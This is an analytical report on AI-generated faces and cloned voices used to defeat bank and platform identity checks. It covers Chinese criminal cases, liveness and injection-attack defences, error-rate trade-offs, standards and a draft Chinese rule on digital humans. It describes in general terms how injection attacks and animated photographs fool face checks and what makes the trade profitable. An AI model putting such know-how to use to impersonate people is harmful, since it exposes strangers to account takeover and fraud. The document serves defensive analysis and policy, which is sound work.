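Even the least successful clones were more than 4,000 times as likely as a real stranger to pass. Raising the threshold would be a poor remedy. Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, according to Hong and colleagues, and the best clones' average scores fall within that range. A threshold high enough to exclude most of those clones would also reject many real customers.

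The experiment tested one verification model, which the researchers trained themselves on a public dataset, so it does not support the abstract's claim that cloned voices can easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems". The acceptance rates also cover only voice matching, without a detector for synthetic speech. A bank that uses such a detector, or asks for a second proof of identity, should do better than the table implies.

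*The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, a 2026 medical study, gives some independent support. It cloned the voices of patients who were about to lose much of their tongue to surgery, so that they could keep a voice that sounded like their own. Three speaker verification models gave the clones average similarity scores of 0.933, 0.969 and 0.806. The clones generally scored about as high as other recordings of the same patient and higher than recordings of other people.

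The lowest of those averages came from the same type of model that Hong and colleagues used, yet it is well above all three averages in their table. The comparison is loose because the languages and recordings differed, but it suggests that cloned voices can score higher than they did in the Mandarin tests. Cloning did not work equally well for every patient. One patient's clone scored only 0.500 on that model, while most of the others scored around 0.8.

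## Documented cases of AI-made faces defeating identity checks

Chinese police and courts have documented several cases of people using AI-made faces to pass companies' identity checks. The typical defendant was a small trader who turned strangers' photographs into short videos, used them to pass a platform's face check, and charged 100 yuan (about US$14) or less for the result.

### The Jiaozhou case

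The largest of these cases comes from Jiaozhou, a city within Qingdao in Shandong province. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that police had arrested 14 suspects in four provinces and seized more than 80 computers and phones, 60 cloud servers and more than 50,000 AI-made face videos. The group had sold more than 80,000 accounts and illegally made more than 600,000 yuan.

The suspects started by buying personal records through an overseas chat app for 5 to 10 yuan each. Each record contained a person's name, identity number and photographs. Investigators told Xinhua that some of the data on this market came from hackers who had broken into poorly protected institutions, and some from employees who sold their employers' files. Dealers then resold it several times.

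The suspects used foreign AI tools to sharpen the photographs and turn them into videos of a face blinking or shaking its head. When a social media or short-video platform required a face scan, they used an injection attack to submit the video. If the attack worked, they had a real-name account in a stranger's name. Because the tools were foreign, the suspects could fall outside the evasion ban if the ban covers only services offered to the public in China.

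Buyers used the accounts' wider publishing rights to advertise overseas gambling and pornography sites. Xinhua's headline describes the trade as fraud, but this advertising is the only use of the accounts that the article covers in any detail.

Most of the suspects were unemployed and around 20, and the youngest had just turned 18. Zhou, one of the ringleaders, had run a short-video studio. In a report by the Qingdao broadcaster 青岛广电, *你的照片，可能已被AI做成刷脸视频贩卖！8人团伙在青岛落网* (2026), Zhou described giving up the studio, experimenting with AI out of curiosity, and then finding people who needed accounts.

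According to the same report, the Jiaozhou People's Court had convicted eight people of infringing citizens' personal information by November 2026. It sentenced them to between eight months and five years in prison, fined them, and confiscated their illegal gains.

The two reports almost certainly describe the same case, although neither refers to the other. They quote the same police officer and give the same number of videos, and the broadcaster's total of more than 140 seized devices matches the sum of Xinhua's figures, 80 and 60. Neither explains what happened to the other six suspects.

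OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), an AI incident database entry dated 16 March, describes a Qingdao case with more than 50,000 face videos. The CAC published its draft after the case became public, so it could have known about the case, but officials do not mention it in any of their published arguments for the draft.

### What a fake account earned

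The police officer told Xinhua that the group sold many of its accounts for 30 to 50 yuan, while the Qingdao broadcaster gives a range of 20 to 50 yuan.

| Price per account | Income from 80,000 accounts |
|---|---|
| 20 yuan | 1.6 million yuan |
| 30 yuan | 2.4 million yuan |
| 50 yuan | 4 million yuan |
| 7.5 yuan | 600,000 yuan, the reported gains |

At Xinhua's prices, the group should have taken in four to nearly seven times the reported gains.

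The 600,000 yuan may be what remained after costs. Di, another defendant, estimated that 50% to 60% of the videos passed the check on a dating platform. If each failed attempt used up a record, the data for each successful account cost between about 8 and 20 yuan, or roughly 670,000 to 1.6 million yuan for all 80,000. Subtracting the higher figure from sales of 2.4 million yuan leaves 800,000 yuan, so data costs alone would not explain the whole gap.

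The group may also have sold the rest of its accounts for much less. The officer gave a price only for "many" of the accounts, and a buyer who wanted thousands would expect a discount. Or the police may have counted only the money they could trace. Xinhua notes that buyers and sellers mostly used virtual currency, which made the investigation harder. It is unclear from the reports which explanation is right.

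The 80,000 accounts also outnumbered the 50,000 videos. If about half the videos passed, the group would have had to open about three accounts with each successful one to reach that total. That is possible if the group used the same face on several platforms. The group may also have deleted some videos before the police arrived, or sold accounts that it had not made itself.

Di's estimate is the most useful number for anyone designing an identity check, although it is one defendant's recollection about one type of platform. A seller breaks even when the pass rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the price of an account:

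break-even pass rate = cost of a record / price of an account

If records cost 10 yuan and accounts sell for 30, one attempt in three has to succeed for the trade to break even. If records cost 5 yuan and accounts sell for 50, one in ten is enough. Di's group had a success rate well above both levels. A platform that let through only one fake in twenty would make the trade unprofitable at any of these prices.

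In practice, the sellers could hold out a little longer than this by trying the same record on several platforms and charging more if accounts became scarce.

Labour also limited production. Di needed about ten minutes to make a video and made at most 30 or 40 a day. At that rate, eight people would need five to seven months of daily work to make 50,000 videos. The Jiaozhou group had plenty of servers, but making the faces was still slow, and better software could remove that limit.

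### Passing checks for customers

Two men in Shanghai sold the same service on a much smaller scale. According to 上观新闻's *90元一次！“AI换脸”骗过人脸识别，两男子代证实名认证获刑* (2026), a local news report, they found software in 2025 that could deceive a platform's face check. From October 2025 to January 2026 they used it to verify accounts for customers, who sent them other people's identity card photographs and snapshots. They also bought unverified accounts and strangers' personal details online, used the details to verify the accounts, and sold them.

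In March 2026 police noticed the service, which was advertised at 90 to 100 yuan a time, and they arrested both men on 19 March. Auditors found that one had made a little over 10,000 yuan from 230 accounts and the other almost 8,000 yuan from just over 160. The Huangpu District People's Court gave them suspended prison sentences of ten and eight months, with fines of 4,000 and 3,000 yuan.

At the advertised price of 90 yuan each, 230 accounts would have brought in 20,700 yuan, about twice the gains the auditors found. The men's own purchases may explain part of the difference. Multiplying an advertised price by the number of accounts is a poor way to estimate what a seller earned, which makes the gap in the Jiaozhou figures less surprising.

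The *Yangtse Evening Post* reported in July 2026 on an older case from Rugao, in Jiangsu province, in which three people ran a service for unlocking WeChat accounts between July 2020 and March 2021. Their customers were marketers and criminals who had taken over other people's real-name accounts and been locked out for breaking the platform's rules. To get back in, they needed the face of the person who had verified the account.

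The three defendants bought or received that person's identity number and photograph and made a video of the face blinking and opening its mouth. They earned about 52,000 yuan between them. In July 2022 the Rugao People's Court sentenced them to between eight and eleven months in prison, suspending two of the sentences. The case is now in the national database of cases that judges consult for guidance.

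The Rugao defendants were doing this more than five years before the CAC published its draft, so tools available in 2020 could already defeat at least one platform's identity check.

### The Hangzhou judgment

A case involving only a few accounts brought the problem to a national audience. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published it in 2026, and state television covered it on 25 October, according to 经视直播's *2人用AI生成视频逃过平台人脸核验* (2026).

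The two defendants, Zhang and Wang, obtained phone numbers, profile photographs and identity details through an overseas social media app. They charged customers to pass real-name checks for them, and also sold delivery addresses and shopping-cart contents from strangers' shopping accounts, China National Radio reported. They entered nearly 30 accounts, according to the People's Daily Online commentary.

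A fraudster who knows where someone lives and what they are about to buy can pose convincingly as the shop. The reports on Zhang and Wang do not identify who bought the information, but in an earlier case in the same city, a group sold personal information to fraud organisations. AI Incident Database's *インシデント 806* describes how the group animated still photographs to get past the face checks of major platforms. After Hangzhou police investigated, officers arrested four suspects in three provinces. The group had reportedly made 200,000 yuan.

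The case against Zhang and Wang was a public-interest claim, a civil suit that a body such as a prosecutor's office brings over harm to the public. The court found that the defendants had infringed the personal information rights of "numerous unspecified" people and damaged the public interest. It evidently meant a wider group than the owners of the 30 or so accounts, since those owners were identifiable.

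Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant at the court, explained the reasoning to China National Radio. An ordinary leak exposes information, but these defendants had broken through the identity check that protects it. Because people cannot change their faces, victims might later lose control of accounts, lose property or be impersonated. Ye concluded that courts should not judge such conduct only by individuals' losses.

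This reasoning is strongest as an argument about trust. If a platform's check accepts an animated photograph, anyone whose photograph is online is exposed, including people Zhang and Wang didn't target. But that exposure comes from both the weak check and the two people who exploited it. The commentary put much of the blame on platforms that had been slow to improve their checks, or had bought them from outside suppliers and then denied responsibility for the failures, but the orders it reports apply only to the two defendants.

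The court ordered them to apologise publicly and pay 5,857 yuan in public-interest damages, or about 200 yuan for each account they entered. The total is less than either of the Shanghai defendants made. The commentary said the sum was small but sent a strong signal. The payment alone is a weak deterrent, though, and the reports do not mention whether Zhang and Wang also faced criminal charges.

### Bank accounts

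In a case that state television covered in August 2026, a graduating student called Wu bought access to a service that turned photographs into videos that could pass the face check on one bank's payment platform. Wu then advertised to fraud gangs. 中国反邪教's *大学生用AI人脸伪造视频盗刷超5万元 被判刑* (2026), which carries the item, reports that more than 50,000 yuan was stolen and that Wu was convicted, but it does not name the court or give the sentence.

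The gangs first won victims' trust by posing as customer service staff of a short-video platform or as video game streamers, and offering to cancel an automatic payment or give away game items. They then persuaded victims to install remote-control software on their phones, through which the gangs obtained their personal information. Wu used that information to have the face videos made.

According to the judge, the group strictly divided its work and had a "guarantee mechanism" to stop members from leaving with valuable information and keeping the proceeds. Wu evidently did not need to know how to make a fake face, since a website generated it.

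In Hong Kong, which has its own police and legal system, fraudsters used eight identity cards that their owners had reported lost to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, CNN reported in February 2024. Police said that on at least 20 occasions the fraudsters had tricked face recognition software with deepfakes of the people pictured on the cards. The figures do not include how many of the loans were paid out.

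None of these cases involved a voice check. In the best-known attack on one, described in *Vice* in February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a date of birth and an AI copy of his own voice to get through the telephone check of Lloyds Bank in Britain and hear his account balance. Because Cox was testing his own account, the attack showed a weakness in the check rather than a crime. There is therefore less evidence for the part of the evasion ban that concerns voices than for the part about faces, and most of it comes from demonstrations like this one and laboratory tests such as those of Hong and colleagues.

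### Deceiving a check and deceiving a person

News reports often use "AI face-swapping" to describe both defeating an identity check and deceiving someone by impersonating their friend, relative or boss.

The most famous case of AI-made faces deceiving a person, rather than an identity check, took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were AI imitations.

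Losses like Arup's are misleading evidence of how badly identity checks are failing, because deceiving a person and defeating an identity check have very different economics. A fraudster who deceives a person needs only one victim with authority over a lot of money, and can spend weeks preparing for one call. The Jiaozhou group earned a few yuan from each account and needed tens of thousands.

The distinction also affected the charges in the Shanghai case. Police had referred the case to prosecutors as illegally obtaining computer data. Prosecutors changed the charge to illegally controlling a computer system, because the two men had used AI to deceive the face-checking program into letting them through "voluntarily", as 上观新闻 puts it, rather than breaking into the platform to steal data it already held. The court accepted the new charge.

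The prosecutors had good reason to put "voluntarily" in quotation marks. Software that accepts a fake face has produced a wrong result without making a decision, unlike a person who is tricked into handing over money.

Wu's case involved both kinds of deception. The gangs tricked the victims to get their information, and the face videos then fooled the bank's software. Warnings about suspicious callers could have prevented the first step, and a better liveness test the second. If police recorded the case only as telephone fraud, their statistics would not show that an identity check had failed.

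### What the police count

At a press conference on 24 July 2026, Jiang Guoli, head of the Ministry of Public Security's criminal investigation bureau, described three main types of AI crime, *Science and Technology Daily* reported. Criminals use AI to forge identities so they can enter the systems of government bodies and companies and steal information and property. They also use it to pose as acquaintances or authority figures to defraud people, and to generate online rumours.

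The first type comes closest to what the evasion ban covers, but Jiang gave case numbers only for rumours, saying police had handled more than 170 such cases and dealt with more than 190 people in the first half of 2026. The *Beijing News* account of the press conference gives the same figures and none for forged identities.

Jiang also reported more than 600 inspections of AI services in the same six months and more than 30 enforcement actions, ranging from warnings to closures. These figures cover AI services of every kind, with no separate count of any that had helped someone pass an identity check.

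Much of what Jiang said about prevention concerned people who might be deceived. The police look for patterns such as frequent video calls from strangers and silent calls that may be recording someone's voice. The national anti-fraud app lets users upload a suspicious video, recording or picture to check whether AI made it, but this doesn't help victims who never see the fake.

Without official figures on defeated checks, the main evidence is individual cases, which are a skewed sample. The Jiaozhou investigation began in July 2025 when officers patrolling the internet found someone openly selling personal data. In Shanghai, police found an advertisement for the service itself. Neither report mentions a platform detecting the fake faces. Police are likely to find sellers who advertise and miss people who make fakes for their own use, so the true number of attacks could be much larger than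 the published cases suggest, though the cases can't show by how much.

Criminals do not always need a fake face to get an account in someone else's name. In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published ten model cases of personal-data crime, listed in 齐鲁晚报's *公安部公布打击侵犯公民个人信息犯罪10起典型案例*. In one, a group in Shenyang offered people a few hundred yuan to come in with their identity cards, pose for photographs and register business licences and online shop accounts. The group sold the accounts for 100 to 300 yuan each, and gambling and fraud gangs ended up using them to move money. In another, a group in Gansu province bought real-name social media accounts from their owners and resold them to fraud gangs abroad.

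The Shenyang accounts cost several times as much as those from Jiaozhou, perhaps because they could be used to receive payments. Their registered owners were real people who had appeared in person with their own identity cards. Even a perfect liveness test would have accepted them, and the evasion ban would not apply because nobody used a digital human.

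## How identity checks can resist synthetic faces and voices

Companies have several defences against artificial faces and voices, though each one misses some kinds of fake. An employee of a large Chinese bank told China National Radio that the bank's remote face check involves much more than the mouth-opening and head-shaking customers see. The software may also examine the image's noise, light, texture and depth.

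### Examining the image

Noise tests examine the faint random grain that a camera's sensor adds to every picture. An AI-made face doesn't come from a sensor, so its grain may look wrong or differ from the grain of the wall behind it. Lighting tests compare the shadows on the face with those in the rest of the scene. Texture tests look for skin that is too smooth, or for the dots of a printed photograph. Depth tests check whether the nose shifts further across the picture than the ears do when the head turns, which doesn't happen with a flat image.

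These tests can catch a fake whether the impostor shows it to the camera or injects it. They work worst on poor images, because cheap cameras and video compression smooth the grain out of genuine faces too. Depth tests are also weak against a live face swap, since the impostor's own head supplies realistic movement. Detectors also go out of date, because they are trained to spot the flaws that existing AI generators leave, and the next generator may leave different ones.

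NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal services, require companies to search all submitted images for signs of forgery and recommend that people review the software's decisions. An employee who checks a customer by video must also make random requests, such as asking the customer to move an object in front of their face. Face-swapping software then has to redraw the face around the object, which may expose the forgery.

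### Checking where the image came from

A company can also check the source of an image instead of its content. In device attestation, a protected part of the phone holds a secret key that the phone's owner cannot read. The phone uses this key to sign a statement that nobody has altered its system software, and the company's server verifies the signature. In a stricter version, the camera signs each image, so an image from anywhere else has no valid signature.

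Attestation could stop even a flawless fake if the impostor injects it, as the Hangzhou defendants did. It does not stop a presentation attack, because a genuine camera pointed at a screen will sign a faithful recording of a fake face. Image analysis is more likely to detect a presentation attack, so the two defences work best together.

The main obstacle to signing by the camera is that many webcams and built-in cameras lack this protection. For that reason, experts from the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) consider it technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. A bank that required it today would turn away many honest customers.

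Companies that cannot demand attestation look for signs of injection instead. NIST requires controls of this kind, which might detect, for example, software that imitates a camera, a program that imitates a phone, or a jailbroken phone. But the impostor owns the device and can tamper with much of what it reports, so finding no signs of injection does not rule it out.

Companies can also compare one check with another. No living person moves exactly the same way twice, so if two videos are identical, at least one is a replay. This matters because, as the EAB experts warn, an attacker who has found a way to inject one video can repeat the attack on a large scale. The Jiaozhou group may have used the same faces on several platforms. No platform could have noticed that alone, so platforms have good reason to share attack samples.

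### Detecting synthetic speech

A synthetic speech detector checks for traces of the software that made the sound, such as unnatural timing or odd patterns at high frequencies, so it can reject a clone that a voice-matching system accepts. This is useful because matching alone accepted many of the clones Hong and colleagues made.

Telephone lines carry a narrow range of frequencies, which removes some of the traces that detectors use to identify synthetic speech. A detector trained on older speech generators may also miss the flaws of newer ones. If an attacker plays a genuine recording of the customer, there is no synthetic speech to detect.

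Some people, such as the tongue-surgery patients whose voices doctors cloned, have good reason to use an artificial voice. A bank's voice-matching software would accept the cloned voices as the patients' own, but a good detector of synthetic speech would reject them as attacks. A bank that uses such a detector needs another way for these customers to prove who they are.

### A second factor

Zhang Xiaohan, the Fudan University researcher, advised China National Radio's listeners to turn on two-factor authentication in their apps, so that logging in requires a second proof besides their face, such as a code sent to their phone. An impostor with only a photograph then can't log in, however convincing the fake made from it. NIST's rules require the code to have at least six random digits, so a single guess has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A code sent to a phone must also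 expire within ten minutes.

A code is much less useful when someone opens a new account, because an impostor can supply their own telephone number and receive the code. The company can reduce this risk by first confirming that the number belongs to the person named on the account. Codes can also fail when a fraudster controls the victim's phone. The gangs in Wu's case persuaded victims to install remote-control software, which could have let the gangs read any code that arrived.

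NIST also requires companies to notify people after a successful identity check and explain how to dispute it. Companies must send the notice to an address or number they have validated. The notice would not prevent a fraud like the one in Jiaozhou, but people could learn from it that someone had opened an account in their name.

### Monitoring after login

In *Science and Technology Daily*, the security expert Wei Jiaqi listed monitoring customers' behaviour among the defences that companies should combine. A platform might notice one device opening dozens of accounts, or a bank might hold a large transfer from an unfamiliar phone to a new recipient.

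This kind of monitoring does not depend on the quality of the fake. It could have worked well against the customers in the Jiaozhou case, whose accounts advertised gambling and pornography sites. It would have been less likely to work in Hangzhou, where the defendants looked at delivery addresses and shopping carts, as the accounts' owners also did. It also starts only after the impostor has gained access to the account, when some of the harm may already have happened.

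### Why operators hesitate to be strict

Engineers use two error rates to describe a liveness test. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the test accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the test rejects as attacks.

APCER = attacks accepted / all attacks

BPCER = genuine users rejected / all genuine users

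Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 checks, of which 100 are attacks, and its test has an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 1%.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Genuine users | 989,901 | 9,999 | 999,900 |

The test stops 95 attacks but also rejects 9,999 genuine users. Because genuine users far outnumber attackers, fewer than one in 100 of the people it rejects are impostors, even though both error rates look low.

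If the company adopts a stricter test, with an APCER of 1% and a BPCER of 3%, it stops four more attacks but rejects another 19,998 genuine users, or about 5,000 for each extra attack stopped. Some of these users will try again, while others will call the helpdesk or switch to another company. Operators therefore hesitate to apply strict tests to everyone.

Companies can instead apply the detector only where the risk is high, such as checks from a new device or before a large payment. If 10,000 risky checks contain 80 of the 100 attacks, the original test stops 76 of them and rejects about 99 genuine users. Compared with testing every check, this stops 19 fewer attacks but rejects about 9,900 fewer genuine users. Whether this is better depends on how much harm the missed attacks do.

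Allowing retries helps both genuine customers and impostors. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, three attempts give a 14% chance of at least one success. At the most favourable Jiaozhou prices, a seller needed one success for every ten stolen records to break even. With a 5% pass rate, the trade would therefore lose money if each record allowed one attempt, but three attempts could make it profitable. Real attempts are not independent, because a poor fake tends to fail for the same reason each time, so 14% is probably too high, but limiting retries still matters almost as much as the detector.

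### What independent tests have found

RIVR, the US government's test of commercial systems, shows how hard it is to avoid both rejecting genuine people and accepting attacks. Biometric Update reports that, of the 12 systems that required no action from the user, eight met the organisers' limit for rejecting genuine people, but only one also met the limit for accepting attacks.

| System | APCER | BPCER | Rejections per million genuine users |
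|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Idemia Public Security | 3.3% | 4.8% | 48,000 |
| An unnamed system | 0% | About 6% | About 60,000 |

Paravision's system only analysed the image and took 2.3 seconds. The other two required the user to do something, and Idemia's check took 23 seconds on average. So requiring more of the user did not guarantee better security, although the only system in the table that stopped every attack did require user action.

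A good result in one test may not carry over to the next. Idemia's liveness detection caught every attack in an earlier US government test, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. In RIVR, the company's system let 3.3% of attacks through. The products and attacks may have differed between the tests, so the results do not show that the technology got worse.

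RIVR covered only presentation attacks, so the small test by Firc and colleagues is a better guide to injected AI video.

Wei told *Science and Technology Daily* that tests must include the newest generators, unknown methods and complex combinations of attacks, not only known samples. One way to do this is to train a detector without any fakes from one generator, then test it on those fakes. NIST requires companies only to test their software against "available" fakes and to tell clients on request which kinds they used and how many got through. A company can meet that requirement and still know little about how well its software will detect next year's fakes, so the error rate it reports is best read as an optimistic estimate.

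### What technical standards require

China's national standard for remote face recognition, the Standardization Administration of China's *Information Security Technology* (GB/T 38671), dates from November 2020 and has a basic and an enhanced level. At the basic level, a system must reject at least 99% of attacks (an APCER of at most 1%) and pass at least 95% of genuine users (a BPCER of at most 5%). In the invented example, a system that just met both limits would let one attack through and reject almost 50,000 customers.

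The basic level's attack tests are out of date. They cover printed photographs, photographs on a phone screen and paper masks, but not the moving faces that defendants used in Jiaozhou, Shanghai and Hangzhou. Only the enhanced level also tests edited video, faces computer-animated from photographs, and silicone masks. A platform could meet the basic level and still accept the typical fake in the Chinese court cases.

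Other parts of the standard are less outdated. Both levels require a limit on failed attempts. The Standardization Administration of China also tells operators to report only whether a person passed, not the similarity score, because an attacker who saw the score could use it to improve a fake step by step. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. A standards catalogue still listed it as valid in October 2025, and Zhang cited it in November 2026 as one of the country's safeguards. In September 2024, an alliance of financial technology companies in Beijing's Zhongguancun district published a newer, voluntary specification for the finance industry on detecting fake faces.

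Beijing's police have proposed a local standard, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求* ("Security technical requirements for virtual digital human"), that covers the security of digital human systems but not of the identity checks they might be used to deceive. A bank's digital human, for example, would have to be tied to a real employee and the institution. The draft that the authorities released for comment in 2026 has no issue or effective date.

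One of its requirements could still help the operators of identity checks. Digital humans would have to carry a hidden label that survives compression and cropping, and a check that could read these labels could reject any face that carried one. But impostors would use tools that add no label, as the Jiaozhou group might have done with its foreign software, so a missing label would not prove that a face was real.

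The international standard for testing liveness detection is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2nd edition, 2023). It explains how to test a system and report the results, but leaves the choice of defences to the maker. According to ISO/IEC's summary, it does not cover injection attacks.

European standards bodies have gone furthest towards filling that gap. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), explains how to plan tests of injection defences. It applies to other biometrics as well as faces, so it can cover voices. CEN approved it for provisional use, initially for three years, and Sweden's standards institute issued its own edition in February 2026. The specification excludes presentation attacks, so a company also needs separate tests for those.

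European rules are starting to give the specification practical force. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* describes requirements for certified defences against both injection and presentation attacks in identity checks for the European Union's digital identity wallets and qualified electronic signatures. The international version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, started from the European text. It was a working draft when its comment period closed in June 2025, and Biometric Update still described it as under development in July 2026. The EAB expects it to grade attacks by difficulty, which would make it harder for a company to advertise success against only the simplest ones.

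NIST's final SP 800-63-4 guidelines, published in July 2025, require checks to let through fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. This limit is not directly comparable with China's 1%, because NIST's measure covers the whole check, including matching, while China's covers only liveness detection. NIST also requires defences against injection but sets no maximum error rate for them. It warns that liveness detection makes injection harder but is not enough to stop every case.

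### When a company may insist on a face scan

China's main rules on face recognition deal more with consent and privacy than with fakes. The *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security issued together, took effect on 1 June 2025. Under Article 10, a company may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and it must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to customers who refuse a face scan. Other national rules override this where they differ, so a rule for banks, for example, could still require a scan.

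Article 12 forbids anyone from misleading, defrauding or coercing people into a face check on the grounds that it is needed to handle their business or improve service. Companies that rely on consent must obtain it separately and let people withdraw it easily.

The alternative to a face scan protects people who don't want to share their facial data, but it can also create a weak point. If a bank accepts either a face scan or a password, an impostor who has the password can skip the face scan. A bank that offers this choice instead of requiring both therefore needs each method to be secure on its own.

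The privacy rules also limit how companies can look for fakes. Article 8 requires face data to stay on the device that collected it unless a law provides otherwise or the person separately consents to sending it over the internet. A bank that wants to analyse image noise on its own servers would normally need that consent. Developers have more freedom because the rules do not apply to face data used for research or training algorithms in mainland China.

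Article 14 requires encryption, access controls, and measures to detect and prevent intrusion. These measures mainly protect stored face data from theft, which would make it harder for groups like Jiaozhou's to buy it. The Cyberspace Administration of China did not mention liveness detection or set a maximum error rate in these rules. The rules cover only faces, so people have no right under them to refuse a voice check.

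### Proving identity with a key

Article 11 encourages companies to use state identity services before collecting faces themselves. Rules for one such service, issued by the Ministry of Public Security, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments, took effect on 15 July 2025. The service gives people a "network number", which is a string of letters and digits with no readable personal details, and a "network certificate" that carries the number. A platform can then confirm someone's identity without receiving their name or identity number in plain text.

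The Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a broader scheme on 18 June 2026, in draft rules on "distributed digital identity", and took comments until 18 July. Registration would be voluntary, and the Ministry of Public Security would verify people before the system issued them a real-name credential. Each user would hold a private key, a secret number that can produce digital signatures. Anyone with the matching public key could check a signature but not forge one.

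In a typical login of this kind, the website sends the user's phone a new random number, the phone signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature. The website does not check the user's face, so a copy of it would not be enough to log in. The user may unlock the key with a face scan on the phone, but an impostor would then need the phone as well.

The scheme could also help the performer who wants an assistant to handle a bank account. Article 12 of the identity draft would let users issue credentials that authorise someone else to act for them. With such a credential, the assistant could act openly instead of using the performer's digital double to pass a face check.

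A system that uses keys must still establish who someone is at registration. If an impostor can deceive that check, the system will issue a genuine credential to the wrong person. Replacing a lost key presents the same problem, because someone has to decide whether the person asking is the rightful owner. The identity draft tells users to look after their keys but has no article on replacing lost ones. Keys also wouldn't stop account sellers like those in Gansu, who could sell access to the key along with the account.

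Central verification would replace many weak checks with one that the police could make much stronger. Any flaw in that check would be more serious, though, because a false credential might work on every platform that accepted it. On balance the change should help, because platforms would need to collect fewer face scans and could no longer save money by buying a poor liveness test. But the CAC only encourages platforms to accept centrally verified identities, so face scans are likely to remain common.

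### Who should bear the responsibility

Many of these defences cost money and inconvenience customers, so someone has to decide how much protection is enough. Wei, who works for a security company, told *Science and Technology Daily* that impostors should face legal consequences, but that platforms and their suppliers must also keep improving their checks. Wei also said nobody should shift the risk to ordinary users.

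The case for holding operators responsible is strong. They choose the liveness test, set its threshold and decide how many retries to allow, and they can see attacks that victims cannot. The people whose photographs the Jiaozhou group bought may never have used the platforms that accepted their faces, so being careful with their own accounts would not have protected them.

Operators also have little incentive to protect such people. In the invented example, the company hears from 9,999 angry customers, while the five successful attacks may harm strangers who never find out. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore loosen the test. Making it pay for some of the harm would correct that incentive.

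Operators can reply that they don't control their customers' phones and that, as Zhang pointed out, analyzing every request thoroughly is expensive. Liability for every successful fake could also push them to reject more honest people or collect more personal data than they need. These are good objections to requiring perfect checks, or equally strict checks everywhere, but they don't justify accepting an animated photograph, allowing unlimited retries or ignoring one device that opens hundreds of accounts.

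Wei's proposal to grade security requirements by risk addresses most of these objections. A bank transfer or access to someone's personal records would need several defences, while a low-value service could use a simpler check. Small companies that could not afford to build a strong check could use a state identity service. But the grading would have to count harm to outsiders. The person whose name is on a social media account could lose much more than the 30 yuan it may be worth to its buyer.

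## How the draft would enforce the ban

Under the draft, companies that run digital human services would do much of the enforcement by watching for and stopping misuse. Officials would inspect the companies and impose penalties.

In a hypothetical case, a website animates photographs. Most customers upload old family portraits, but one uploads the photos from 35 strangers' identity cards in a day and asks for a short video of each face nodding. Di, one of the Jiaozhou defendants, could make about that many videos in a day.

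### What the website would have to do

Article 15 requires providers to monitor security risks, give early warning of them and prepare for emergencies. Huang explains that providers must combine software with human review. The website's software might flag this customer because the faces belong to 35 people, the pictures come from identity cards, and nodding is a movement used in identity checks. An employee who compared the videos would have little doubt about their purpose.

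According to Digital Policy Alert, a provider's duty to act begins when it discovers that a user is doing something illegal. A provider could not avoid this duty by failing to monitor users, because that would break Article 15. It is less clear whether a provider that monitored users but missed illegal activity would also be in violation. The CAC could treat every missed user as a violation, or it could require only that a monitoring system exist, in which case even a useless one would be enough.

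The website must also keep logs and help inspectors. Huang cites Articles 15, 17 and 23 together for these duties. A log linking each upload to an account and a time could be the best evidence of who made a video.

Neither Huang nor CTILS mentions how long providers must keep these logs. An older version of the Cybersecurity Law, quoted in the Beijing police's penalty guide *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, required network logs to be kept for at least six months. Six months is short for this kind of crime. Police arrested the two Shanghai defendants about five months after the pair began offending, so a service that deleted its logs after six months would have been only weeks from losing the earliest ones.

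Once the provider discovers the misuse, it must respond promptly. Digital Policy Alert lists the possible measures as verifying the user's identity again, warning the user, restricting functions and ending the service. CTILS attributes the provider's operating duties to Articles 15, 16 and 20 but does not match each duty to an article. The response measures are most likely in Article 16, directly after the monitoring duty. Both accounts introduce the list with "including", which suggests that a provider may choose among the measures rather than trying each in turn.

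A warning makes sense for a customer who has animated a colleague's photograph as a joke. But it would mainly give someone with 35 strangers' identity cards time to download the videos, so in that case the website should block downloads first.

A face scan would not reliably verify this customer's identity, because the customer makes videos designed to pass face scans. A code sent to the customer's phone or a comparison with payment records would be harder to fake. Confirming the customer's identity would give police a name, but it would not justify letting the work continue, since the customer can be at most one of the 35 people in the pictures.

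If the provider discovers a significant risk, it must immediately suspend or end the service, deregister the digital human and "eliminate the impact". A batch of strangers' identity cards would plausibly count as such a risk. The website would then have to disable all 35 digital humans and the customer's account.

Eliminating the impact is harder, because the customer may already have used the videos to open accounts elsewhere. The website could alert the police, the platforms or the people in the pictures, but neither Digital Policy Alert nor CTILS lists a duty to do so. Such a duty would probably limit the harm more than anything the website can do on its own system. The website would also need to preserve the evidence, for example by blocking access to the videos while keeping a copy for investigators.

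### Consent before anyone makes a video

Article 7 could stop this customer earlier, because it requires separate consent from each person whose face goes into a digital human. The person must agree to that particular use, so accepting a website's general terms is not enough. The person must also be told the purpose and possible impact, CGTN reports, and a guardian must consent for a child under 14.

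A breach of Article 7 is easier to prove than a breach of the evasion ban. To enforce the evasion ban, the CAC has to connect a video with an identity check, which usually happens on another company's system. Under Article 7, it only has to show that someone used a person's face without consent. The CAC can also act against the use of stolen identity cards under Article 14, which requires providers and users to work with data from lawful sources.

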